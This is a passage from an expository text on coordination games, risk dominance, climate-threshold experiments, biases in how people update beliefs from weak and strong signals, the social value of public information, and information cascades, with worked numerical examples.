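because she loses 1 whenever the other stays out. At the cutoff she must be indifferent between investing and staying out, so k = 1/2. The size of the error has dropped out of the calculation, and the cutoff is the same however good the research is.

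Investors who follow the reasoning through will not play any other way. Suppose σ = 0.1. An investor with a signal below 0 stays out whatever the other does. If her signal is 0.1, there is a 24% chance that the other's is below 0. Even if the other invests in all remaining cases, her expected payoff is only 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, so she stays out. This argument rules out investing at signals up to about 0.15. Once neither investor invests below 0.15, the same argument rules out investing at signals up to 0.25, then 0.31, and so on towards 1/2. Similarly, anyone with a signal above 1 invests, so investing is the better choice at signals above 0.85, then above 0.75, and so on down towards 1/2.

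As in the electronic mail game, the doubt begins in states where acting makes no sense and spreads to states where it does. If θ is 0.4, each investor would gain 0.4 if both invested. But with σ = 0.1, each invests with a probability of only 16%, so both invest less than 3% of the time. With more accurate research, at σ = 0.01, they practically never invest. Whenever θ is between 0 and 1/2, the investors pass up a profit that both can see, unless errors in their research push both signals above the cutoff.

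The cutoff selects the *risk-dominant* choice, a term from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an action is risk dominant if it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to take either action. Investing is risk dominant only if θ is above 1/2. Acting in the electronic mail game is not risk dominant, because an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 2 loses on average. In the game between North and South with the original payoffs, hostility is risk dominant even though both countries prefer mutual peace, because each side has to think the other is at least 67% likely to be peaceful before it will keep the peace.

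Morris and Shin extend the result to a large crowd of investors, each of whom earns θ − 1 plus the proportion of the others who invest. The cutoff is still 1/2. They also answer the objection that nobody thinks through endless rounds of reasoning. An investor who assumes that every proportion from none to all is equally likely, and makes the best choice on that basis, reaches the same cutoff. So the theory requires only a crude rule of thumb, but it has to be this one. An investor who instead stops after three rounds of the argument has ruled out investing only below 0.25, and might well invest at 0.4.

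A unique cutoff also requires the public report to be imprecise compared with the investors' private research. *Global Games* (Yildiz, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives a condition for uniqueness in the two investors' game when the errors are normally distributed. If the private error is 0.1, the condition guarantees a single cutoff only if θ typically differs from the public report by more than about 0.17. When the report is more accurate than that, there can be two stable outcomes again. At an expected θ of 0.3, both investors may then invest or both may stay out, and the theory no longer determines which. A good public report can therefore make it possible for a group to avoid the risk-dominant outcome, but it cannot guarantee the better one.

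### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Ann, Ben and the investors would all act if they were sure the others would, but such assurance is not enough in every collective problem. Suppose a group must pay to prevent a disaster, which strikes if the total falls short of a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with countries' efforts to cut greenhouse gases in mind. They found that groups cooperated even when they did not know how large the loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

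A second experiment tested how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation fail. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten. Each player had €31 and could spend €11 of it on chips for the group. Each player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Players first announced a non-binding group target and a non-binding pledge of their own, then chose once how many chips to buy. Some groups knew only the range in which the threshold lay. For them, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had chosen, with every value in the range equally likely.

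| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row all had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the last row, only one group bought enough chips to have any chance, and its chance was 7%. The average threshold was always 150, so the groups failed because of the spread around it.

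When the threshold is 150 and everyone buys fifteen chips, each player ends up with €32.50. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 the chip would have paid him, but triggers a loss of €15, so each player has good reason to buy the last chip. If nobody buys any chips, each is left with €16, and no single player can do better by buying some. This is a coordination game with a good and a bad outcome, and most groups reached the good one.

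If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the group does best to buy all 200, which leaves everyone with €30. But the last chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, and he saves €0.95 by not buying it. If the other nine buy all their chips and he buys only the cheap ones, he can expect €38. Every player has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, the group buys exactly 100 chips, disaster is practically certain and each is left with €20. Even the cheap chips are then not worth buying. In the laboratory, most players in these groups bought either ten chips or none, and only two of the hundred bought all twenty.

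This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each player does better by not cooperating even when the others do. Trust, which players lacked in the coordination games, cannot solve it, because a player who is sure that the others will cooperate has even more reason to leave it to them.

The point at which one game turns into the other follows from the same comparison. If the range is W chips wide, the last chip is worth 15/W to its buyer in reduced risk and costs him €0.95 net. Buying it is worthwhile only if W is less than

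15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8

Ranges of 0 and 10 are below this line and ranges of 20 or more are above it, which matches where behaviour changed. With a loss of €30, the line would be at 31.6, so groups facing a range of 135 to 165 would again be playing a coordination game. The formula also suggests why uncertainty about the size of the loss did so little damage in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. When the threshold is known, the last chip needed to reach it determines whether the whole loss occurs, so only the average size of the loss matters to a player who is not especially averse to risk.

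The difference between the two sides of the line is large and statistically clear, though each row has only ten groups. Because mutual confidence does not solve the problem beyond the line, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries would need a way to enforce contributions. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade to make countries comply.

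### When even the odds are unknown

The students knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but governments worried about an ice sheet don't know how likely each threshold is. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) compared the two situations in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. Each player in a group of six had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.

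Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it would be one of thirteen values from €0 to €240, all equally likely. For the remaining groups, one ball drawn from 52 at the end set the threshold. Another participant had spread the balls over the thirteen values however he or she liked, without knowing what they were for, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew the distribution.

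| Threshold | Average total | Lowest and highest total | Groups that paid at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | €121.2 | €120 to €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Known odds | €101.4 | €58 to €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Unknown odds | €83.0 | €26 to €118 | 0 of 10 |

The average total in the second row is not evidence of failure, although uncertainty did make some groups pay much too little. Every euro paid in is a euro the group can no longer keep, so with known odds a group maximizes its expected earnings by paying €100 and accepting a 54% chance of disaster. The average group paid very close to €100, far more than the maximum of €40 that the theory predicts for purely selfish players.

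The groups that faced unknown odds are harder to judge because there is no single best total to compare them with. An agent who judges each option by its worst case would pay nothing, since in the worst case all the balls are on €240 and any smaller group total is wasted. The players were not that pessimistic, but they paid less on average than the groups with known odds. With ten groups of each kind, that gap is uncertain. Dannenberg and colleagues compared only these two kinds of group, allowing for how each had started, and found no significant difference in what the groups paid after the first round.

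A group's first payments mattered a great deal. Before the first round, players proposed a target for the group, and the average proposal was between €121 and €125 in all three situations. With unknown odds, these proposals were a poor guide to what a group went on to pay. First-round payments were a much better guide, and their correlation with later payments was 0.78. The group that ended on €26 had begun with €6, and the one that reached €118 had begun with €14. Part of this correlation may only mean that generous people are generous in every round. But 40% of the players who faced unknown odds said that they had paid less than they planned because the others paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold. Players can learn more from another player's early payment than from a promise, because the payment costs money.

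### Warnings that arrive halfway

Some natural systems may give early-warning signals, such as stronger feedbacks, as they approach a tipping point. If these signals narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough, they might turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a coordination game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with the same six-player game and 240 people in Australia. Three kinds of group began with a threshold that could be anywhere between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

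| Information about the threshold | Average total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no measurable effect. The sharper one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, which shows that a group can change course after a poor start. Its effect on the probability of avoiding the loss is less certain, because with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 42% and 61% could be due to chance. Even after the sharper warning, only two groups in ten paid enough to guarantee avoiding the loss, which took $22 per player to cover the highest possible threshold.

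Hurlstone and colleagues note that wide uncertainty did less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where the chance of avoiding the loss fell almost to zero. The repeated rounds may have helped, because players could see who was paying. The difference in threshold ranges also matters. Here the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, so a group that paid $101 had a 42% chance of avoiding the loss, whereas a group that bought only the cheap chips in the earlier experiment just reached the bottom of the range.

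A warning can also show that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. For *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) recruited 750 people online and put them into groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions of the game. Each player had 40 tokens. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was now between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. This is like aiming to limit warming to 2°C and then learning that the danger lies nearer 1.5°C, though Hurlstone and colleagues caution that the numbers in the game do not correspond to real costs.

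The warnings made people pay more. All the groups that received the sharper warning paid at least 100 tokens, the average of the original range, compared with 80% of the groups that received no warning. But only 36% of the groups with the sharper warning and 28% of those with the vaguer one reached 150 tokens, the average of the new range. This was not clearly better than the 28% among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

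Late timing probably explains some of this. By halfway, the groups had contributed roughly the 60 tokens that would have been best for them under the original range. To reach 150, they needed about 90 more, and five players could contribute at most 100 in the remaining five rounds. Nearly everyone therefore had to contribute the maximum in nearly every round.

Even when groups knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64% of them reached it. Every group with a known threshold of 100 succeeded. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that certainty alone may not be enough for groups to reach a demanding threshold.

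The reasoning behind risk dominance suggests why. Suppose, to simplify, that each player pays either a full share or nothing. With a threshold of 100, a player who pays 20 tokens keeps 20 if everyone else pays and 2 if someone doesn't. If she pays nothing, she keeps 4. She should therefore pay if she thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that all four others will pay. With a threshold of 150, she has to pay 30 and keeps 10 or 1, so that chance must be at least one in three. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be at least 76% likely to do so, compared with 58% for the lower threshold. In both versions everyone knows the state and would gain if all of them paid, but with the higher threshold each player needs to be more confident that the others will pay.

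## When do people read too much into weak evidence?

A firm that sees a rival invest, or a player who sees the others pay early, has to judge how strong that evidence is. In most of the models so far, agents judge this correctly, but real people tend to infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones.

Take a signal that is right 55% of the time and a reader who starts with a belief of 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2, so the signal should move her belief to 55%. If she takes it for a signal that is right 65% of the time, she uses a ratio of about 1.9 and arrives at 65%. With several independent signals that agree, the odds multiply each time and the gap widens:

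| Agreeing signals | Correct belief | Belief if she takes each for a 65% signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
| 2 | 60% | 78% |
| 3 | 65% | 86% |

A person who misreads weak evidence in this example lets one signal shift her belief as far as three should. If she needs to be 75% sure before she acts, she acts after two agreeing signals, although the evidence justifies acting only after six.

### Knowing the direction but not the distance

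Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, start from the fact that the direction of news is usually much clearer than its strength. Praise from a manager suggests that a promotion is more likely, but few people could say by how much. Their model defines a signal's strength, S, as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A signal that is right 55% of the time has a strength of 0.20, compared with 0.62 for one that is right 65% of the time and 2.20 for one that is right 90% of the time.

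The person in the model knows which way to update but can only estimate S. Her estimate is right on average and tends to be higher for stronger signals, but she knows it is noisy. She also has a general expectation of how strong such signals are, so she settles on a value between her estimate and that expectation. This raises her reading of weak signals and lowers her reading of strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues prove that overinference turns into underinference at exactly one strength.

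If strengths and errors follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (normal in the logarithm), the strength she perceives is on average

k × S^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. It equals the variance of true strengths, in logarithms, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of her errors. With no errors, β is 1 and she reads every signal correctly. With very large errors, β is close to 0 and she gives every signal the same middling strength. The reader who treats a 55% signal as a 65% signal could be such a person, and she would treat a 90% signal as a 65% signal too.

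Shading an unreliable estimate toward what she expects is sensible. If she took each rough estimate at face value, she would be right on average at every strength, but her individual errors would usually be larger. Her estimates are badly wrong when her expectation doesn't fit the situation, for instance when she is used to fairly strong signals and now faces a stream of very weak ones.

The model assumes that people notice the signal and know whether it is good or bad news. Someone who ignores faint news will underinfer from it. The model does not predict overinference when people can't tell whether the news is good or bad, because they tend to stay near their old beliefs.

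### Cards and basketball games

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviewed decades of laboratory experiments and found that people changed their beliefs too little (underinference) overwhelmingly more often than too much (overinference), even from small samples. But Augenblick and colleagues noticed that when these experiments gave people a single signal of the standard kind, it was always right at least 60% of the time, so nobody had tested weaker signals of that kind.

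A repeat of the standard experiment used 500 online participants and sixteen signal strengths, from signals that were right about 50.5% of the time to ones that were right about 95%. A computer picked one of two decks with equal probability, a green one with more spades or a purple one with more diamonds. Participants knew how many cards of each suit the decks held, saw one card from the chosen deck and gave the probability of each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward to work out.

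Nearly everyone updated in the right direction. On average, they treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at signals that are right 64% of the time. With the estimated values, k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, a 55% signal produces a belief of about 56%, and a 90% signal a belief of about 83%. A single weak signal therefore does little harm to the average participant, who is much closer to the truth than the reader in the example. The harm comes when these errors add up. If people misread ten agreeing 55% signals in this way, they reach 93% instead of 88%.

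The bias was larger in people who scored worse on a short reasoning test, and it shrank with practice, as expected if it comes from imprecise estimates. When participants could pay to see cards, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones, given what the information was worth to them.

A second card experiment, with another 500 people, varied the prior to test whether the result came from *base-rate neglect*, the habit of giving too little weight to the prior. Participants neglected the prior slightly, but allowing for this hardly changed the pattern.

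Card-deck tasks resemble a maths exam, so the third experiment asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of an imaginary professional game. Each fan learned the score, the time left and the actual chance of winning, then saw whether a team scored on each of four possessions and revised their estimate of that chance after each one. The revisions were compared with correct answers from a calculator built on past games. A late basket is stronger evidence of the result than an early one, but fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of the weight they deserved. The switch from too much weight to too little came around the third quarter.

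| Experiment | Answers analysed | β | Signals at which the bias switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, equal priors | 3,964 | 0.76 | right 64% of the time |
| Cards, varied priors | 7,500 | 0.61 | right 68% of the time |
| Basketball | 8,000 | 0.41 | equivalent to right about 55% of the time |

The last figure follows from the estimated curve for basketball, where k is 0.40. The point at which people switch from reading too much into evidence to reading too little into it therefore depends on the setting and isn't always 64%. A basketball fan may treat a 60% signal as weaker than it is, while a card player treats it as slightly stronger than it is.

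### Betting and financial markets

Traders in a live market know things that researchers don't, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief. Augenblick and colleagues instead use a property that holds whatever information the traders have. If someone updates correctly, the movement of her belief equals, on average, the fall in her uncertainty. They measure the uncertainty of a belief p by p(1 − p), and its movement by the sum of its squared changes.

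A belief that rises from 50% to 53% and then falls back has moved by 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, while its uncertainty has not changed. This can happen occasionally to a perfectly careful person, but if it happens all the time, she is reacting to noise. After only two signals, the reader who takes 55% signals for 65% signals has moved her belief by 0.042 on average, while her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.038.

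The strength of news in a market is also unknown, so the researchers used the time left until the outcome as a proxy. They studied more than 5 million transactions on Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other, covering about 260,000 events in soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football. Early in a game, the odds moved more than the news justified, and later they moved too little. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, much as it did among the fans.

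With correct updating, a line fitted to the average movement in odds against the average fall in uncertainty would start at zero and have a slope of 1. In all five sports, the line started above zero, so odds moved even when there was almost nothing to learn. The slopes ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, so movement increased by less than it should have as the news became more informative.

The financial data covered options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018, with 955 expiry dates. The prices of these options imply probabilities for the index's future level. Months before expiry, the daily news hardly reduced uncertainty, yet the implied probabilities kept moving back and forth. About ten trading days before expiry, the pattern reversed. The slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk.

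The market results are less direct evidence than the experiments. Base-rate neglect can also make beliefs move too much, and speculative trading may make prices react more than the traders' own beliefs do. Neither explains why movement goes from too much to too little as the outcome approaches, unless its effect also changes over that time. The strongest reason to accept the explanation is that the experiments, where the correct answers are known, show the same reversal.

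### Extreme evidence and reliable evidence

*Strength* has an older meaning in psychology that differs from the likelihood ratio. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012), first published in 1992, distinguishes the strength of evidence, or how extreme it looks, from its *weight*, or how statistically reliable it is. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) summarises the theory that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight, which makes them overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others.

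Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Three heads in three tosses give a 77% chance that the coin is biased towards heads. Ten heads in seventeen tosses give the same chance, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and both results have a surplus of three. But three out of three looks much more striking, so someone who attends mainly to the proportion of heads will trust that result more.

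In a related result, Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards than to one card that was as informative as all of them together. The shortfall was about the same at every signal strength. Someone who sees three 55% signals at once may therefore overrate each of them and still stop short of the 86% in the example, because underrating the number of signals is a separate error that can partly offset the first.

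### Noticing that something has changed

How much people should change their beliefs in response to a signal depends only partly on how reliable it is. When they are watching for a change, they also need to know how often changes happen. Suppose a machine starts the day in working order, and after an hour an inspector checks one item and finds it faulty.

| | Stable machine, noisy check | Unstable machine, precise check |
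|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breakdown in the hour | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of a faulty item, broken / working | 60% / 40% | 90% / 10% |
| Correct belief that the machine has broken | 3% | 69% |

An inspector who thinks mostly about the faulty item might say 30% in both cases. This is ten times too high for the stable machine and less than half the correct figure for the unstable one.

People react primarily to the signals they see and only secondarily to the system that produces them. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, called this error *system neglect* and tested it in three experiments. The experiments varied how precise the signals were and how likely the system was to change, as Li, Massey and Wu (2013) describe in *Learning to detect change*. Later work has relied on the result, which Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) summarise as relatively more underreaction in unstable environments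 with precise signals, and relatively more overreaction in stable environments with noisy ones.

System neglect would lead a government that watches a long-peaceful border through poor sensors to see too many changes. If the border were volatile and the sensors good, the same habit would make the government too slow to notice a real change.

### More possibilities and more features

Most of the experiments with cards and coins have only two possible states. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) shows that adding a third can turn underreaction into overreaction. It begins with an asset that is equally likely to be good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance. After a price rise, the belief that the asset is good should go from 50% to 70%, but people usually raise it by less. If the asset could also be one of three intermediate types,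 with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five types are equally likely, a price rise should raise the probability of the best type only from 20% to 28%.

Ba and colleagues argue that nobody can keep five possible states fully in mind, so people focus on the ones most typical of what they have just seen. After a price rise, they focus on the good asset and give it too much probability. They then process the news imprecisely, which makes them react less. This imprecision has the larger effect when there are only two states, so people underreact, but the focus on typical states outweighs it when there are many, so they overreact. In the experiments, most participants overreacted with as few as three states, at every signal strength tested, and overreaction grew as the number of states rose to eleven.

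On this account, laboratories usually find underreaction and financial markets overreaction because markets are more complicated, whereas Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that the news in markets is often weaker. Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because a bet on whether a team wins has two outcomes throughout the game, yet the bias in sports bets still reversed as the end approached. Imprecise processing alone is not enough either, since it explained the results of Ba and colleagues' experiments poorly as soon as there were three states.

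*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) explains how the pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones can fail to hold. In its model, a signal's strength depends on several features, and people adjust only partly for each, depending on how much attention they pay to it. People who neglect a single feature show the pattern. Neglecting several features can make the pattern more pronounced, but it can also make people too sensitive to a feature they do notice, so that they overreact to both weak and strong signals.

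Opinion polls show how this could happen. The strength of a poll depends on the size of the lead and on how many people answered. Suppose a reader notices the lead but assumes that every poll has the usual thousand respondents. If the polls she reads have only fifty, she will read too much into both a two-point lead and a ten-point lead. Bastianello and Imas report experiments that support the model.

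### Two weak signals of a rare event

People can also underestimate evidence that is strong only in combination. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) ask how likely a newborn is to have a genetic trait after testing positive on two tests, A and B. The trait is found in 1% of newborns. Of those who test positive on A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on B, 20% do. The two tests are independent among babies with the trait and among babies without it.

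The answer is 98.3%. The prior odds are 1 to 99. To raise the probability from 1% to 70%, test A must have a likelihood ratio of 231, and to raise it from 1% to 20%, test B must have one of 24.75. Together they give

(1 / 99) × 231 × 24.75 ≈ 57.8

or about 58 to 1 in favour of the trait.

Test B is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio twenty times that of a 55% signal. It seems weak because the condition is so rare that most babies who test positive are healthy. A single alarm on North's radar seems weak for the same reason. The error here is therefore consistent with underinference from strong signals. Two 55% signals, by contrast, are weak evidence because together they justify no more than 60% confidence.

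Piccione and Rubinstein put a version of the question to students in New York and East Anglia, describing the trait only as very rare. Of 93 respondents, 3% gave a roughly correct answer. Only about a fifth answered above 70%, the probability given by test A alone, even though a second positive test had to raise it. A fifth averaged the two figures and said 45%, and others multiplied them or picked the larger one. The students earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so some may not have tried hard. But the correct answer also surprised many of Piccione and Rubinstein's colleagues, who knew probability theory.

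Someone who averages signals does not accumulate evidence. If the reader of the 55% signals took each for a 65% signal and averaged them, she would believe 65% after three agreeing signals, which happens to be correct. She would still believe 65% after ten, when the correct belief is 88%.

Piccione and Rubinstein also give an example with two jurors, who must both vote to convict for the defendant to be convicted. The jurors initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, and each receives an independent clue that is wrong 10% of the time. They want to be at least eight-ninths sure before they convict. One clue of guilt raises the probability to 50%, and two raise it to 90%, which is enough to convict. Jurors who combine the evidence correctly can each vote according to their own clue, because a vote matters only if the other juror votes to convict. They then convict 81% of guilty defendants and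 1% of innocent ones. Jurors who instead average their separate estimates get only 50% when both clues point to guilt, so they never convict.

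## How can all sides be confident and wrong at the same time?

A person who reads too much into weak evidence may do a group little harm if other people err in the opposite direction. Suppose 101 people each have a private signal about a yes-or-no question, and each signal is right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, most of the signals will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 people have read the same signal, they will all agree on the wrong answer 40% of the time.

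Errors that overlap only in part also limit what a group can know. Take n estimates of a number, each with a typical error of s, and let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. The average of the estimates has a typical error of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and averaging a hundred estimates cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single estimate's. If ρ is 0.25, averaging cuts it only to about half, and adding more estimates hardly helps. The average of the hundred is then about as accurate as the average of four estimates with independent errors.

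### A report that everyone reads

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows how the wish to match others can make a shared error worse. In its model, each agent in a large crowd chooses a number, and loses more the further that number is from the state θ and the further it is from everyone else's numbers. The weight on matching the others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Matching is a zero-sum contest, because agents who guess the others' choices well gain at the expense of those who guess badly. The group as a whole therefore does best when all the numbers are close to θ.

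Each agent sees a public signal y and a private signal x. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β that of the private one. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses

(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β)

If r is 0, agents weight each signal according to its accuracy. As r rises, they put less weight on the private signal and more on the public one.

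The investor in the earlier example read 0.2 in a public report and 0.8 in her own research. The report's typical error was 2 and her research's was 1, so α is 1/4, β is 1 and her best estimate of θ is 0.68. If r is 3/4, however, she chooses 0.5, because the weight she puts on the report rises from 20% to 50%.

She can reach this choice by thinking about the others. Suppose they all choose their own best estimates, which give one-fifth weight to the report and four-fifths to their own research. She expects their research to average 0.68, so their choices should average 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.584. Her best response is a quarter of the way from there to her own estimate, at 0.608. If the others reason in the same way, their choices also move closer to the report, and her best response falls to about 0.56. Further rounds of this reasoning bring her to 0.5.

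No one in this crowd misjudges the evidence, yet the result can be worse than if the report did not exist. With r at 3/4 and β at 1, the average squared distance from θ is as follows:

| Precision of the report (α) | Weight on the report | Average squared error | Error if weights followed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
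| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A more precise report contains less noise, but it also persuades agents to put more weight on the noise that remains. To see which effect is larger, write the average squared error as N/D², where

N = α + (1 − r)²β and D = α + (1 − r)β

Its derivative with respect to α is (D − 2N)/D³. The error therefore grows with the precision of the report when D is greater than 2N, which simplifies to

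α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above 1/2, meaning that agents care more about matching each other than about being right. Morris and Shin also show that more precise private signals always help.

Many readers took the result as advice to central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that it supports openness. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 3/4, so more public information can do harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as a single agent's private information. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private agent, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than those of private forecasters. If the two kinds of signal are equally precise, the crowd does better with the public signal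 than without it, whatever the value of r.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply with the same title, but pointed out that the relevant comparison for deciding whether to publish at all is with no report. Publishing a report is better than not publishing one only if α/β is above 2r − 1. This threshold is 1/2 in the table and approaches 1 as r approaches 1.

They also gave an example in which a flawed conventional wisdom has already affected everyone's private signals. A central bank can obtain two equally precise measurements of θ, one of which contains the same error as the conventional wisdom. Publishing the average of the two gives a report with an error variance of 1/2, while discarding the tainted measurement raises the variance to 1. Yet with r at 1/2, the agents' average squared error is 0.39 after the more precise report and 0.35 after the less precise one,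 because the more precise report repeats an error that the agents already share. Svensson thinks a more sensible benchmark is a bank whose tainted measurement contains only half as much of the common error, in which case publishing the best estimate is better.

*Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) found that the case against a central bank publishing information becomes considerably stronger when the bank also influences the economy directly through its policy.

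### How much do people rely on public signals?

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, tested the theory on 288 participants in Strasbourg, most of them students. In each round, a computer paired the participants at random and drew a number θ for each pair. Both members of the pair saw a common signal within 10 points of θ, and each saw a private signal that was equally accurate. Their payoffs depended on how close they came to θ, to each other or to both. In the twelve main sessions, once the participants had some practice, they weighted the public signal as follows:

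| Weight on matching (r) | Weight on the public signal in equilibrium | Measured weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 1/4 | 57% | 52% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 77% |

The participants weighted the signals correctly when only θ mattered. When matching mattered too, they shifted their weights in the predicted direction but not nearly far enough. With r at 1/4 or 1/2, practice did not bring them closer to equilibrium. In the last row only matching counted, so a pair could have earned the maximum every time by choosing the public signal. Private signals were useless in that case, but the participants still gave them about a quarter of the weight.

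Cornand and Heinemann found that people act roughly as if they stop after one round of the investor's reasoning. They respond to what others would choose if those others considered only accuracy, but do not consider that the others may be thinking about them. Participants' stated beliefs also showed that they underestimated how much the public signal revealed about their partner's beliefs. If people reason only this far, more precise public information always raises welfare in Morris and Shin's model. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) let participants choose which information to acquire. Participants again reacted in the direction the theory predicts, but less strongly, partly because they paid too little attention to public disclosures.

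These experiments make it less likely that agents' desire to match each other is enough, by itself, for a noisy announcement to mislead a whole market. A shared signal is still dangerous, because even agents who give it exactly the weight its accuracy justifies will all make the same error when it is wrong.

### Following the people in front

People can also come to share an error by watching each other, without any public report. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee published one model of this process, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed and begins with a simple case.

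Ann, Ben and Carol decide one after the other whether to adopt a new product. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has a private signal that is right 60% of the time. They see any earlier choices, but not the signals behind them or how the product turned out. They cannot choose when to move, unlike the firms that wait for someone else to build.

Ann has only her own signal and follows it, so Ben can infer her signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, leaving him at 50%, and he follows his own. Either way, Ben's choice reveals his signal too.

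Suppose Ann and Ben have both adopted the product. Carol then knows of two favourable signals. If her own is unfavourable, it cancels only one of them, so she still thinks the product 60% likely to be good and adopts it. She would also have adopted it with a favourable signal, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. That person is in the same position as Carol and also adopts, as does everyone after that. This is an *information cascade*, in which people choose the same action whatever their own signals show. If Ann and Ben have made different choices, Carol learns nothing from them and the process starts again with her.

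Both signals in a pair are right with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both are wrong with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the remaining 48% of cases they disagree and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is a wrong one is

0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 31%

The chance that no cascade has begun falls to 11% after three pairs and to less than one in a thousand after ten. A thousand people may then choose the bad product because of two misleading signals, even though their thousand signals together would almost certainly have shown that it was bad. The order of the signals can also decide the outcome. If two favourable signals come before two unfavourable ones, everyone adopts the product, and if the order is reversed, nobody does.

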